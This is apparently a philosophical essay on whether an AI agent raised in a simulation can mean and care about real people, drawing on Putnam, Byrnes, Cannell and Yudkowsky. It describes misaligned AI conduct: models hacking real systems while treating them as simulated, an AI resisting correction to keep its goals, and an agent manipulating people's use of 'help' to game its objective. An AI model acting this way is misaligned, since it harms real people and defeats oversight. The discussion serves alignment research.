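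One reply is that the second step is false, because a causal chain can connect a speaker to something even if the speaker can't describe the chain. Cappelen and Deutsch give the example of Max, who knows little about a man named Alfred except that he is a doorman at a bar in Hoboken. Alfred has an identical twin. If the twin had been given that name and had done everything Alfred did, Max would have heard the same things but would have been thinking about the twin. Max doesn't need to distinguish the brothers, because the history of the name determines which one he is thinking about.

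If this is right, and real people taught the agent the word "harm", the word could refer to real harm even if the agent had never wondered who was human. People can talk about arthritis even when they are wrong about who the experts are, and the agent's mistake about who is human would be similar.

But the chain works just as well when it leads to a referent the designers don't want. If the agent learned "harm" from speakers inside the simulation and the word originated with them, the chain ends in the village, and the agent can no more notice this than Max can notice which twin he is thinking about.

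Another reply is that the agent has to pick out its teachers but can do so without the word "human". It could think of them as "whoever taught me this word". Teaching depends on minds and causes, so "taught" should apply outside the village much as "deceive" does, and "me" refers to the agent wherever it is. The description could therefore refer to a real person even if the agent had no word for real people.

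DeVault, Oved and Stone (2006) point out in *Societal Grounding is Essential to Meaningful Language Use* that a learner can use a mental symbol to represent what another speaker meant, and that the symbol then stands for the thing itself. The learner may know for certain only that the symbol is connected to the thing through that speaker. So an agent that defers to its teacher need not use "harm" as an abbreviation for "whatever my teacher meant".

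It can be unclear whom the agent's description "whoever taught me this word" refers to. Suppose a nurse named Ruth enters the simulated village as a shepherd and teaches the agent the word "harm". The agent has no reason to distinguish the shepherd's body from the mind that chooses his words. The description still seems to refer to Ruth, just as "the person who just spoke to me" refers to the caller during a phone call and not the handset. But the agent learns most words from many speakers. If it heard "harm" from four hundred speakers, and humans controlled only two of them, the description fits the simulated characters at least as well as it fits Ruth.

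If all the teachers were speakers inside the simulation, the description would correctly identify those who taught the agent the word. The agent would defer to them and mean what they meant, but this would not help it refer to the real world. If a teacher was a scripted character, "whoever" might by luck apply to the human who wrote the script.

### Building deference into learning

Designers could also skip the descriptions and build deference into how the agent learns and accepts correction. DeVault and colleagues developed a proposal of this kind from a failure of their own program, COREF. The program talks with a person about shapes on a screen and tries to get the person to identify one of them, in their example a solid rectangle that isn't quite square. COREF counts a rectangle as a square if its length divided by its width is at most 1 + ε, where ε is a small allowance for measurement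 error, so it announces that the shape is a square. The user eventually objects that there is no square. COREF can't interpret the objection, so it ignores it and says that the square is solid.

DeVault and colleagues think COREF doesn't mean square by "square" because it makes no effort to keep its use of the word in line with other people's. They don't blame its inaccurate rule, since plenty of people have inaccurate beliefs about elms and can still talk about them. Nor do they blame its lack of a camera, since someone who has never seen an elm can still ask about one.

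They call this effort *societal grounding*. It has two parts:

- The agent's symbol must mean the right thing, either because the agent has perceived examples of it or because the agent uses the symbol for what another speaker meant.
- The agent must keep trying to get the thing right. When somebody credible says something with the word, or the agent sees something relevant, it has to adjust its beliefs and its ways of recognizing things, as far as its other goals allow.

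An improved COREF, described but not yet built, would respond to the objection by asking whether the solid shape isn't a square. If told that it isn't, COREF would accept this and change ε. "Square" would mean square throughout the conversation, while COREF's understanding of squares improved.

This avoids the regress, because COREF can learn from a human without having a concept of a human being. The designers decide whose messages count as corrections, and their word "human" refers to humans. Similarly, an agent in the hospital could learn from what the nurses tell it without first having a theory of what nurses are.

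In the village, however, the agent might use the same symbol both for the simulated dogs it has perceived and for what Ruth means by "dog". Perception and deference would then give the symbol different meanings, and the proposal doesn't settle which one it has. The duty to learn from experience makes this problem worse, because nearly all the agent's experience of dogs is of simulated ones.

If only speakers inside the simulation corrected the agent, its commitment to getting the word right would lead it to use the word as the villagers do. Similarly, an improved COREF whose users called every rectangle a square would soon call every rectangle a square too. DeVault and colleagues recognize that a system may have to decide whether two users mean different things or one of them is wrong, but they leave open how it should decide. On their account, anyone can be an expert if they have perceived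 the thing and others choose to borrow the word from them. Villagers who had seen hundreds of simulated injuries could therefore be the village's experts on harm.

Patrick Butlin has a related proposal for machines that know the world only through text. His example is a chatbot that diagnoses illnesses. It knows that a tattoo is an ink mark on the skin, so when a user describes a rash caused by drawing on their body with a marker pen, it calls the drawing a tattoo. The user corrects it, and it changes how it uses the word. Butlin thinks a disposition to follow expert use in this way is enough for deference. The chatbot may know everything in the textbooks about headaches, but it has never had one. Butlin doesn't think this prevents it from sharing our concept of a headache. Similarly, Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, presumably understood "red".

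Butlin accepts chatbots and rejects plain language models because he thinks a machine can represent only what its function concerns. That function must have guided how people made the machine, so a use found for it later doesn't count. An agent raised in simulation might not meet this condition. If the designers trained it in the village only to find out how such agents develop, its function concerned villagers, and sending it to a hospital afterwards wouldn't by itself enable it to represent patients. If they built the village to produce a hospital assistant, its function arguably concerned patients from the start. Even then, it could have spent years accepting corrections from the wrong speakers.

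### How children manage

A two-year-old can't define "competent speaker of English" or check most of what adults tell her, yet she learns words quickly. Experiments suggest she relies on a few habits, some of which would help the agent more than others.

Children seem to assume that words name kinds of things, even when they can't identify the kind. Psychologists used to give a familiar object a new name, such as "sud" for a birthday cake, and then ask children to pick another sud from objects such as a top hat, a pie and a present. In one such study, three- and five-year-olds picked the object with the same shape on 62% of trials, which suggested that their words referred to shapes. Cimpian and Markman, in *The Absence of a Shape Bias in Children's Word Learning* (2005), argue that the children picked by shape because they had to pick something. Across six experiments, the preference for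 shape disappeared when the objects were more complex or appeared in natural surroundings, or when the children didn't have to choose. Cimpian and Markman also mention a study in which 43% of the participants were unwilling to choose any of the objects, and many children searched the room for a better one, apparently because they thought there were other suds that nobody had shown them.

This habit could harm an agent raised in the village. If it looks for the kind its sample dogs belong to, rather than for anything shaped like them, it may settle on a kind that excludes the hospital's therapy dog.

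Children's willingness to believe surprising labels would be more useful. *Looks Aren't Everything* (2007) reports two studies, one using animals and the other artifacts, with 56 children aged 24 months. The children heard that something that looked like a member of one familiar category really belonged to another, as if an adult had called a catlike animal a dog. In both studies, they were receptive to the unexpected label and drew conclusions from it. There is also evidence that two-year-olds with larger vocabularies accept such labels more readily, even though they are better at recognizing unusual examples for themselves, so deference seems to grow with competence. An agent with the same habit could learn from a nurse that a patient was a person even if the patient looked nothing like a villager.

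It could equally learn from a villager that the patient wasn't one. Children have some protection against bad sources, at least very crude ones. *Distinct Labels Attenuate 15-Month-Olds' Attention to Shape in an Inductive Inference Task* describes an experiment by Keates and Graham in which 16-month-olds used a new word to guess at an object's hidden properties only when a live speaker used it as a noun, in a phrase intended to name the object. If a recording supplied the word, they went by appearances. This works well in a nursery, where a live speaker is a person, but it may not protect the agent, because the village's simulated characters also answer when spoken to.

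Somewhat older children also have an idea of who knows what. Lutz and Keil (2002), in *Early Understanding of the Division of Cognitive Labor*, tested 104 children aged three to five in two studies. Even the three-year-olds could say which observable things a doctor or a car mechanic would know about, and the older children could also judge which of them would know the relevant scientific principles. When the experts were unfamiliar, all three age groups had difficulty with the scientific principles. Danovitch and Noles, in *Categorization Ability, but Not Theory of Mind, Contributes to Children's Developing Understanding*, link this skill to the ability to sort things into categories, not to understanding other minds. An agent that had learned to ask the miller about flour might therefore have much of the general skill. But the hospital would be harder, because the experts there would include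 anesthetists and social workers, whose subjects it had never heard of.

Children do all this without realizing how much they depend on other people. Kominsky and Keil (2014), in *Overestimation of Knowledge About Word Meanings*, call it "misplaced meaning" when people overestimate what they know about words because they underestimate how much they rely on outside sources. Someone might feel sure that she knows how an elm differs from a beech when she knows only that somebody could tell her. In the first two of their four experiments, both children and adults showed the effect, and it was stronger in young children. The third found that adults are aware that outside knowledge is available. The fourth ruled out general overconfidence as the explanation, because adults judged themselves accurately on another task about language.

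If people borrow so much without noticing, it would be strange to require an agent to identify its teachers before it can borrow from them, and this counts against the regress. But a child's ignorance of her sources rarely changes what she refers to, because everyone she might rely on lives in her world. An equally unaware agent could keep borrowing from simulated villagers indefinitely, and if it felt sure it knew what "harm" meant, it might never ask anyone outside the simulation.

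### Meaning elms and finding elms

Deference might give the agent's word "person" the right extension without enabling the agent to tell who is a person, just as Putnam could refer to elms without being able to identify one. Contact with a thing doesn't guarantee this ability either. As DeVault and colleagues note, a system can encounter something through a camera and still fail to recognize the next example.

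Even if the deference argument succeeds completely, patients could still be in danger. Suppose the agent means real people by "person" and knows that it grew up in a simulation. On its first morning in the hospital, it has to judge whether the patients are real or whether this is another simulation, perhaps a test. If it wrongly decides that they are simulated, it may treat a real overdose as an exercise. The opposite mistake usually does less harm, because the agent only wastes time treating simulated patients. Putnam could have asked a botanist about a tree, but the agent can't find out whether the patients are real by asking them, because simulated patients would also say they were real.

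AI models have already treated real things as simulated, with harmful results. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, assessed four incidents in which its models broke into other organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to believe their targets were simulated. By September, it had concluded that their reasoning was biased toward that belief despite considerable evidence against it. For example, researchers showed copies of one model individual results that its tools had returned during the incident, without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely than the original model to see signs of a real system. Another model recognized that its target was a real company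 but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

These models weren't raised in a simulation, and their word "real" seems to have referred to what ours does, but they applied it badly. Believing what people told them wouldn't have helped, because the people who wrote the instructions were mistaken. The models would have done better to weigh the evidence fairly, or to avoid anything that would be harmful if the systems turned out to be real.

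When the most worrying model saw signs that it was on the real internet, it sometimes noted that its next step would work whether or not the internet was real. After researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the setting was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

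## From what a word refers to, to what the agent wants

The Claude model that acknowledged it might do real harm seems to have understood the word "harm" well enough, but it carried on almost as before. The deference argument needs a closer connection between understanding a word and acting on it, because its fourth premise is that the agent's motives aim at what its value words refer to. Putnam, Kripke and Burge explain how words and thoughts come to be about things, but they leave open which thoughts make anybody act, so they don't supply that connection.

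The premise is often true of people. The woman who buys a gold ring wants gold, although she can't recognize it. If a jeweler tells her that the ring is brass, she returns it, even though it looks the same as before. But she may also know that "nutritious" applies to lentils and not to potato chips, and still eat the chips, because her appetite responds to salt and fat, as it did before she learned the word.

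### Kindness and the smile

An agent could resemble the ring buyer or the chip eater, so it helps to keep three things apart:

- What its *word* refers to, which may depend on its teachers and their community.
- What its inner *concept* represents. The concept is whatever the agent uses to sort cases, draw conclusions and make plans, and it may have existed before the agent had a word for it.
- What its *motive* aims at, which is roughly what the agent acts to bring about and would go on trying to bring about if circumstances changed.

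Suppose Ruth, the nurse who visits the village as a shepherd, teaches the agent the word "kindness". The agent learns that kindness means helping people out of concern for them, that an anonymous gift can be kind, and that a flatterer usually isn't. But the village's animators used the same short sequence for every grateful face. Both corners of the mouth rise at the same instant, and the eyes crease exactly four frames later, which no real face does. Whenever the agent helped someone, it saw this sequence and then received a reward, and over the years its motive came to respond to the sequence.

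In the hospital, the agent answers every question about kindness correctly. It can tell which nurse was kind to the frightened man in bed six and which was only polite. But it has no desire to sit with him, because his smile has the wrong timing. Instead, it spends the afternoon in the children's ward, replaying a television cartoon made with the village's animation software.

The agent's word refers to kindness and its concept represents kindness, but the agent wants a pattern that occurs only in animated faces. In another version, the concept is faulty too: the agent thinks anyone who makes people smile is kind, including a cruel comedian. Its word might still refer to kindness by deference, as Putnam's "elm" refers to elms. The designers would then have to correct both the concept and the motive, and correcting the concept wouldn't necessarily change the motive.

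A similar disagreement about smiles comes up in the discussion of *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain like model based RL AGI*, a proposal by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. Byrnes says that people can value the actual moon even if they can't see it. A commenter answers that if you try to care about people's happiness but can't tell a genuine smile from a pained one, in practice you will care about the upward curve of their lips. The example of the ring buyer supports Byrnes, since she wants gold without being able to recognize it. She can do this because she treats the look of the ring as evidence that it is gold, and lets other people correct her judgment. The commenter seems right about an agent that treats the look as the thing itself.

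### How a brain-like agent comes to want things

Byrnes works on the safety of AI that would learn much as a human brain does, the kind of AI Cannell also expects. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarizes his view that the brain has two parts. The *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex, builds a model of the world, makes plans and predicts how well they will turn out. The *steering subsystem* supplies innate drives and rewards. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes compares those drives to an AI's reward function, the part of the program that scores what happens to the AI. Programmers can write this function however they like.

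In the discussion about the moon, the commenter also gives the example of a child who likes sweets. Byrnes's own account of that example shows how the two parts produce a want:

1. The learning subsystem starts with no useful knowledge. It learns to predict what the senses will deliver, and forms concepts as it does so, including one of eating sweets.
2. The steering subsystem doesn't have these concepts, but it can detect a few things for itself, such as sugar. When the child eats a sweet, it sends a reward.
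3. The concept of eating sweets gains value because it was active when the reward came.
4. The child later considers what to do, and plans that involve sweets seem attractive.
5. If the child eats too many and feels sick, the steering subsystem sends a negative reward, and the concept loses some of its value.

None of these steps depends on what any word refers to. When the agent helped a villager, several of its concepts were active at once: the villager being better off, the grateful face, the sound of thanks, and perhaps Ruth's praise. If each predicted the reward about equally well, value could have attached to any of them or spread over all of them. The designers couldn't tell which from the agent's behavior in the village, because helping there always brought the grateful face and the face never appeared without help.

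Social drives complicate this further because the steering subsystem must detect when other people are present. Byrnes thinks humans have innate detectors for things like faces, ways of walking, speech sounds and soft touch. These reliably lead us to care about our families and not about bacteria, but people differ over cases in between, such as flies. An AI with similar detectors might be indifferent to people they miss, or spend resources on the welfare of objects that trigger them, such as teddy bears.

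Byrnes speculates that realistic images once set off these drives in adults. He suggests that people in the Near East generally experienced such images as alive, feeding and dressing their statues and taking them to visit other statues, until a gradual change between about 1300 and 800 BC. If he is right, they presumably still knew what the statues were made of, so their word for stone could have referred to stone without making a statue seem any less alive to them.

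For an AI, Byrnes would build the detectors with ordinary machine learning. These detectors could help a simulation-raised agent more than deference would. A detector trained on real human faces would probably respond to the villagers too, because the animators made them look human. The agent's concern for the villagers could then carry over to people in the hospital, whatever its word "person" referred to. But an unconscious patient with a bandaged face and a tube in his throat would set off hardly any of the detectors, even though he may need help more than anyone else on the ward.

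### Using a crude detector to find a better concept

Byrnes's detectors only start the process. A motive that stayed tied to them would never extend much beyond faces and voices. Cannell's simbox essay, *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, describes a way to extend it, which he calls *correlation-guided proxy matching*.

An innate circuit in an older part of the brain encodes a rough version of some concept, and a circuit in a newer part later learns a much better one. Because the two circuits tend to be active at the same time, the older one can connect to the newer one. From then on, it uses whatever the newer one learns.

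Suppose the innate circuit responds to anything upright that moves and cries out. It will sometimes respond to a scarecrow with a crow on it. But the learned circuit that best matches it might be the agent's whole understanding of its neighbors and what they want, which also covers neighbors who are lying down and silent. A motive connected to that learned circuit would extend to people who don't trigger the innate one. In the hospital, the agent could learn from an unconscious patient's daughter that her father hates being cold, and fetch him a blanket.

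Cannell says the match has to happen during a critical period, in surroundings not too different from those the innate circuit evolved to expect. He gives imprinting as an example of how it can fail. A gosling that sees a person but no goose soon after hatching may follow the person as if he were its mother. Explaining the word "mother" to the gosling wouldn't help, because it hasn't misunderstood a word.

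In the village, only animated figures set off the innate circuit. The learned circuit that best matches it could detect either minds with wants or figures drawn in the animators' style, since circuits for the two would be active at the same times. Cannell remarks that an agent raised in a cartoon world could see only a cartoon reality. He means this as reassurance that such an agent wouldn't guess it was in a simulation, but it is also a reason to doubt that a motive formed in the cartoon would extend to anyone outside it.

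### Where language comes in

An agent could go through all of Byrnes's steps and all of Cannell's matching without ever hearing a word. An agent's motives will follow its value words only if something in its training connects the two.

LaCroix (2024) argues in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* that people can't robustly align an AI's values with their own unless they can communicate with it in language. Simple signals are enough for simple values, but language lets people describe their goals as precisely as they need to. Human children are some evidence that alignment is possible, since parents have only limited control over them but still pass on subtle norms, largely by talking. This is a good case that designers will need language to explain what they want, but it doesn't show that an agent which understands the explanation will want the same thing.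 Children are usually born with drives that make them care about other people, whereas Byrnes assumes that a brain-like AI will by default be a "ruthless sociopath". Such an AI could learn what kindness is and use that knowledge to deceive people.

Byrnes's *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain like model based RL AGI* would connect the phrase "human flourishing" directly to what the agent wants. The designers would find the agent's concept of human flourishing and set its value very high. They could look for the concept by checking which parts of the network become active when someone in a video says "human flourishing". Byrnes notes that they might instead find the concept of a person *saying* "human flourishing", and the agent would then want people to keep saying it. So the designers would also have to check that the concept is active when people flourish and nobody mentions it, and inactive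 when someone says the phrase but nobody is flourishing.

Training could work more gradually, by separating kindness from its usual signs. Some villagers could show gratitude by bowing, or not at all, and a swindler could have the grateful smile. It would be better still to reward the agent in cases where only words reveal what is kind. Suppose it often brings the miller red berries, which he loves, and Ruth writes that this year's berries will make him ill next week. If the agent believes her, it will stop at once if its motive depends on its concept of kindness, but will keep bringing berries as long as he smiles if its motive depends on the smile. Rewarding the agent for stopping in many such cases would push it toward valuing what falls under its concept of kindness, which Ruth's words can change.

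But every miller in these lessons is simulated, so however much the designers vary the villagers, the lessons don't separate being kind to someone from being kind to a villager. Conversation is an exception, as it was for promises. If Ruth writes that her eyes are sore and the agent keeps its letters short, it has been kind to a real person it can't see. A few hundred occasions like this might lead the agent to attach some value to a concept that covers people it has never seen. They might also teach it merely to please its correspondents, which is a different motive from kindness.

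The designers must also decide when to stop this training, which Byrnes calls a dilemma. If they keep adjusting the agent's values to match a stream of labels such as "good" and "honest", the labels will eventually stop matching what the designers intended, for example when new technology creates unforeseen situations. If they stop, the agent goes on learning, its concepts change, and the earlier adjustments no longer mean what they used to. Byrnes finds both options hard to accept but tentatively prefers to keep adjusting, because people already live that way.

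Leaving the village is the kind of change that makes stopping dangerous. Once the agent discovers what villagers are, its single concept of a person may split into one concept for villagers and another for patients. The value it attached to the old concept could carry over to either new concept or to both. As with the Newtonians' word "mass", there may have been no fact before the split about which group the agent cared for, but the agent will still treat the patients in some particular way afterward.

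### What training selected the concept to track

According to *teleosemantics*, a family of theories in the philosophy of mind, a representation is about whatever evolution, learning or design selected it to track. Frogs snap at small dark things that move past them. On one version of the view, the brain state that triggers the snap represents flies, because catching flies kept frogs with that mechanism alive. A frog that snaps at a lead pellet has therefore made a mistake, even though its brain responds to the pellet just as it would to a fly. The theory also explains why a map is about a town and not the other way round. Each matches the other, but the mapmaker adjusted the map to fit the town.

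A rival to the deference argument is based on the history of the agent's inner states rather than the history of its words. Training adjusted the agent's concept of kindness thousands of times so that the agent could better predict villagers. A frog that evolved in a pond where pellets were the only food would represent pellets, and snapping at a fly would be a mistake. By the same reasoning, the agent's concept may represent something about villagers, even if Ruth's word "kindness" refers to real kindness when the agent repeats it.

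Coelho Mollo and Millière's account of language models suggests a reply. They argue that training can select internal states for carrying information about the world. Conversation also trains an agent that learns by talking. Each time Ruth corrects what it says about kindness, training strengthens the states that matched her judgment and weakens the others. Training has therefore selected the agent's concept partly for agreement with her judgments, which track real kindness.

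The strength of this reply depends on what Ruth corrects. If she and the agent discuss only the villagers, then agreeing with her is the same as being right about the villagers, and nothing favors real kindness. If she also describes her colleagues and asks the agent whether one of them was kind to a patient last Tuesday, it can do well only by getting a real case right. Including real cases is fairly safe advice, since Evans's theory supports doing the same for "dog", for a different reason.

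Even so, Ruth's questions would mainly improve the agent's concept. Training selects motives by their effects, and in the village the agent's motive led to villagers being rescued and to rewards. The agent need not want the rewards themselves, even though they selected its motive. On Byrnes's account, the child wants sweets, although reward explains why. The agent could similarly want villagers to be safe. It would want something broader only if the rewards had sometimes depended on how things went for real people.

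### Concepts that match no human category

So far, we have assumed that the agent's concept represents either real kindness or some simulated counterpart. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, argue that it could represent neither. They imagine an AI that searches medical records, weather data, traffic and other data to find out why people in some community are dying younger. It identifies a crucial factor and points to examples of it in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor might be real and important without fitting any human category.

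They also suggest that an AI's *metasemantics*, their term for whatever makes words mean what they do, could involve unfamiliar facts. They think Kripke's and Burge's accounts fit human languages partly because of how humans happen to behave. If we ignored where names came from and never deferred to anyone, some other account would fit our language better. The early language model GPT-3 learned partly from a web archive called Common Crawl, and perhaps the archive's method of extracting and storing text helps determine what "snow is white" means for GPT-3.

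Cappelen and Dever don't accept that just any fact can determine meaning. In their example, Alex claims that a pet rock is saying it's snowing, because in rocks quartz crystals determine meaning. They reply that a proposal has to explain how the facts it mentions could do what meaning does, such as distinguish situations in which a statement is true from those in which it is false. Quartz crystals can't do that, and it isn't obvious that the archive's methods can do much of it either, so the archive example is more useful as a warning than as a theory.

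The warning matters because reward can easily produce odd categories. Suppose that in the village a burned villager, a spoiled harvest and a frozen screen all lowered the agent's reward. The agent might form one concept that covers all three and strongly dislike anything that fits it. No English word has this meaning. An agent that avoided everything in the category would prevent many burns, but it might also leave a patient in order to restart a frozen computer.

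Cappelen and Dever discuss what designers could do in such a case, using Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Nobody can give this law to an AI that has no concept of harm. But the designers could look for a close enough concept among those the AI does have. They would check whether facts about human flourishing determine what the concept applies to, and whether it plays the same role for the AI that "harm" plays for us. This helpfully weakens the fourth premise. The agent's motives wouldn't have to aim at exactly what its words refer to, as long as they aimed at something that rarely differed from it.

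### Telling which one the agent follows

In some situations at the hospital, the agent would act differently depending on whether it aimed at what the word "kindness" refers to, what fits its own concept, or the animated smile. The table assumes that the word refers to what the nurses mean by it.

| Situation | If behavior follows the word | If it follows the agent's own concept | If it follows the smile |
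|---|---|---|---|
| A sleeping patient has lost her blanket | Replaces it | Replaces it | Does nothing, since nobody will smile |
| The cartoon is playing to an empty room | Ignores it | Ignores it | Stays to watch |
| Nurses explain that it can be kind to leave a grieving man alone, which the agent had never thought | Starts leaving such patients alone | Keeps them company until it sees the reason for itself | Takes no interest in him either way |
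| The agent learns that villagers were software and patients aren't | Keeps helping patients, whom the nurses count as people one can be kind to | Depends on whether its concept groups people by their minds or by what they are made of | Doesn't change |

The first two situations are easy to arrange, and if the agent's motive depends on the smile, they could reveal that within a day. The third is harder to interpret, because an agent that only wanted the nurses' approval would also start leaving grieving patients alone. Observing the agent at night, when it has no reason to think anyone will find out, would be more informative. A single agent might also give mixed results, following the smile when it reacts quickly and the word when it has time to make a plan and describe it.

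A capable agent may recognize a test and change its behavior, so designers would also want to look inside the network. They could find the activity that regularly comes before the agent helps someone, suppress it, and see whether the helping stops. They could then check whether the same activity appears when the agent reads about a kind act with no face in view, or only when it sees the animators' smile.

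The designers could run most of these tests in the village, where they can turn off the smile or loop it in an empty barn. They can't run the last test there without telling the agent that its neighbors are software. If they keep that secret, they won't see how the agent responds to the truth until it is already among patients.

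## Whether deference only replaces one proxy with another

A critic of the deference argument can object that an agent which defers to people about "help" will end up pursuing whatever people call "help", which isn't the same as help. Nurses can misuse the word "kindness", for example, and an agent that follows their use of the word can also influence it. The designers would have replaced one proxy, the animated smile, with another. (A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what somebody wants, and an agent that pursues it hard can score well on it without producing what they want.) The new proxy is probably better, since people usually have reasons for calling something help. But a capable agent can talk to people, which also gives it more ways to tamper with the new proxy.

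### Three objectives

Suppose the agent works the night shift and tries to do as well as it can by one of three measures:

- *Real help* is the amount of help the agent gives.
- *Labeled help* is the number of things speakers call "help" by the end of the night.
- *Fixed-use help* is the amount of what falls under "help" as speakers used the word on a fixed date, such as the day the agent arrived.

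The agent can spend the night helping ten patients, for example by fetching water or calling a doctor. Or it can help two patients and spend the rest of the night persuading everyone on the ward to count twenty automatic text messages as help. The messages arrive while the patients are asleep and do nobody any good. For simplicity, count each act of help as one unit, and suppose that on the fixed date speakers applied "help" to all real help and to nothing else.

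| Objective | Help ten patients | Help two and relabel twenty messages | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real help | 10 | 2 | Helps ten patients |
| Labeled help | 10 | 2 + 20 = 22 | Relabels the messages |
| Fixed-use help | 10 | 2 | Helps ten patients |

An agent can pursue labeled help while knowing that the messages are useless. It also doesn't have to be sure of success. If its persuasion works with probability *p* and otherwise achieves nothing, it expects a score of 2 + 20*p*, which is more than 10 whenever *p* is above 0.4.

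Deferring to speakers can give an agent this objective, because calling something "help" doesn't make it help. When the ward starts to call the messages "help", the speakers may simply be wrong about the messages. Their word and the agent's would then still refer to help, and neither would apply to the messages. Or so many people may use the word in the new way for so long that its meaning changes, as the meaning of "Madagascar" did. But the messages still wouldn't be help in the sense in which the agent wants to help tonight. Similarly, if a man wants to be six feet tall, shortening the foot doesn't give him the height he wants, unless he only wanted to be described as six feet tall.

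The critic is right about agents that resemble the man with the dating profile. One such agent wants people to apply the word to what it does. Another wants its future actions to fall under whatever the word means at that time, so it gains if the word's meaning changes, but not if people merely misapply the word. Semantic deference neither gives an agent these motives nor rules them out.

### Words as evidence

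The main reply to the objection is that speakers' words can be evidence of what is valuable without being what the agent values. Someone who wants a warm bedroom may rely on a thermometer, but she won't hold a match under it. The reading is evidence of the room's temperature only while it depends on that temperature, and she knows the match would break the connection. In the same way, a nurse who says "that helped" gives the agent evidence that it helped.

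In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) calculated how such evidence would change an imagined AI's confidence. He uses "Friendly" for what benefits people and doesn't harm them. The AI starts out 90% sure that some action is Friendly, and it knows roughly how often its programmers speak up and how often they are wrong. Out of 100,000 possible cases, the action is Friendly in 90,000, and a programmer says so in 72,000 of these. It is unFriendly in the other 10,000, and a programmer mistakenly calls it Friendly in 100 of them. So if the AI hears "this is Friendly", its confidence rises to 72,000 out of 72,100, or 99.86%. If it hears "this is unFriendly", it becomes 99.90% sure that the action is unFriendly. Even silence raises its confidence that the action is Friendly, to about 95%, because these programmers are more likely to object to an unFriendly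 action than to approve a Friendly one.

Persuasion is easy to add to this example. Suppose the AI can talk the programmer into calling the action Friendly whether or not it is. The programmer then says so in all 100,000 cases, of which 90,000 are Friendly, so the AI is still 90% sure. It has learned nothing, and the action is no more Friendly than it was. The AI has also lost an honest answer that would almost have settled the matter. An agent that uses people's words as evidence therefore has a reason to want the people around it to be honest and well informed.

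To work like this, the agent must represent several things:

- help, as something distinct from anything people say about it;
- how people's words depend on help, including the ways people get it wrong;
- how its own behavior affects what people say.

Semantic deference ensures at most that the agent's word "help" refers to help, but the agent's motive must also aim at help itself. An agent could meet the semantic standard, explain the joke about the calf to a child, and still act only to hear people say "thank you, that helped". In the village, Ruth's praise nearly always accompanied real assistance, so training could have led the agent to pursue either the praise or the assistance.

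An agent that aimed at real help could easily overlook how its own behavior affects what people tell it. A doctor who asks every patient "you're feeling better now, aren't you?" may honestly conclude from the answers that his treatments work, because he hasn't noticed that his question prompts patients to agree. The agent could fool itself in the same way if it didn't understand how much people want to be polite to it.

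The comparison with a thermometer doesn't suit every value word. A thermometer reading doesn't help make a room warm, but a patient's "yes" is often part of how he consents, as well as evidence that he does. The agent still can't produce consent merely by getting him to say "yes", because he hasn't consented if it got that answer by lying about the operation.

### A goal outside the agent's own description

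Yudkowsky calls his proposal *external reference semantics*. The AI treats the content of its goals as possibly mistaken hypotheses about something outside it, not as a definition.

He illustrates the alternative with an AI whose programmer tells it to love its mommy and daddy. The AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. In another version, the programmer protests, and the AI infers that its real goal must be to maximize his satisfaction with its goals, so it proposes to rewire his brain. When he objects, it replies that he will soon be completely satisfied. This AI's objective closely resembles the labeled objective, with the programmer's satisfaction in place of his words.

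Yudkowsky compares three ways in which an AI could represent what it is trying to achieve:

| The AI tries to achieve | What follows | Closest objective |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever its concept of Friendliness contains | It can replace the contents with something easier | Labeled help |
| One particular description of Friendliness | It can't cheat, but it resists correction | Fixed-use help |
| The external thing that its description approximates | It accepts corrections as information | Real help |

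The match with the night-shift objectives is only rough. In the top row, for example, the AI tampers with its own concept rather than with other people's use of a word.

An AI that is certain of its goals resists correction because it expects to fulfill fewer of them if it is corrected. If it has three goals and the programmers want to remove one, it expects to fulfill all three by stopping them and only two by letting them proceed, so it stops them. But if it regards the three goals as its best guess about Friendliness, the programmers' attempt suggests that one of the guesses was wrong. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the AI's description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90% chance of being correct, the plan has about an 81% chance of being Friendly. The AI therefore has a reason to keep listening to anyone who could improve the description.

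Yudkowsky also warns that the design could fail in a way close to the critic's objection. A programmer could attach numbers to an AI's goals, call them probabilities, and let certain signals raise or lower them. Yudkowsky thinks that unless the programmer is very careful, the AI's goals will turn out to be mere proxies for those signals. An agent that had stored "help: 92%" might be working to keep the number up rather than to help. Whether the number represents a belief about help depends on how the agent treats the signals, such as whether it would see any point in faking them.

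An AI also needs some reason to think that its programmers know what Friendliness is, and a young AI believes this mainly because the programmers told it so. Yudkowsky accepts this circularity and thinks it is harmless if the programmers really are reliable, but he says it limits how far the AI can trust them. Honest mistakes should only partly reduce its confidence in them. He says discovering a deliberate lie is one of the things that could break an AI loose from its programmers altogether.

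A simulation-raised agent will almost certainly make such a discovery. Ruth let it believe for years that she was a shepherd. When it leaves the village, it will learn that its world was a simulation and that the people whose words are its best evidence about help had hidden this from it. It might decide that they had good reasons and were honest about everything else. But the designers should expect it to trust them less at the time when they most need it to listen.

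### The pointers problem

John Wentworth described a closely related difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He observes that people care about how things are, not about their own estimates. For example, someone whose friend vanished ten years ago can want the friend to be happy, even though she may never find out.

In his main example, an AI tries to learn what a person wants by showing her pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. In one world a genocide is taking place in an obscure country, but nothing in the pictures draws her attention to it, so she ranks that world as high as a peaceful one. When pictures of news broadcasts show mass graves, she ranks the world low. The AI may conclude that she prefers genocides that stay out of the news. Asking her to rank the AI's possible actions instead would work only if she could foresee their consequences.

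Wentworth says people's values depend on *latent variables*, which a mind infers rather than directly observes, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. The pointers problem is to work out what these variables correspond to in the world, or in an AI's different picture of the world, and to turn that into an objective. Some of them correspond to nothing. For example, an AI can't make ghosts happy for a person who cares about them. More generally, an AI that relies on a person's picture of the world may make bad predictions, but the things she cares about may not appear in its own picture.

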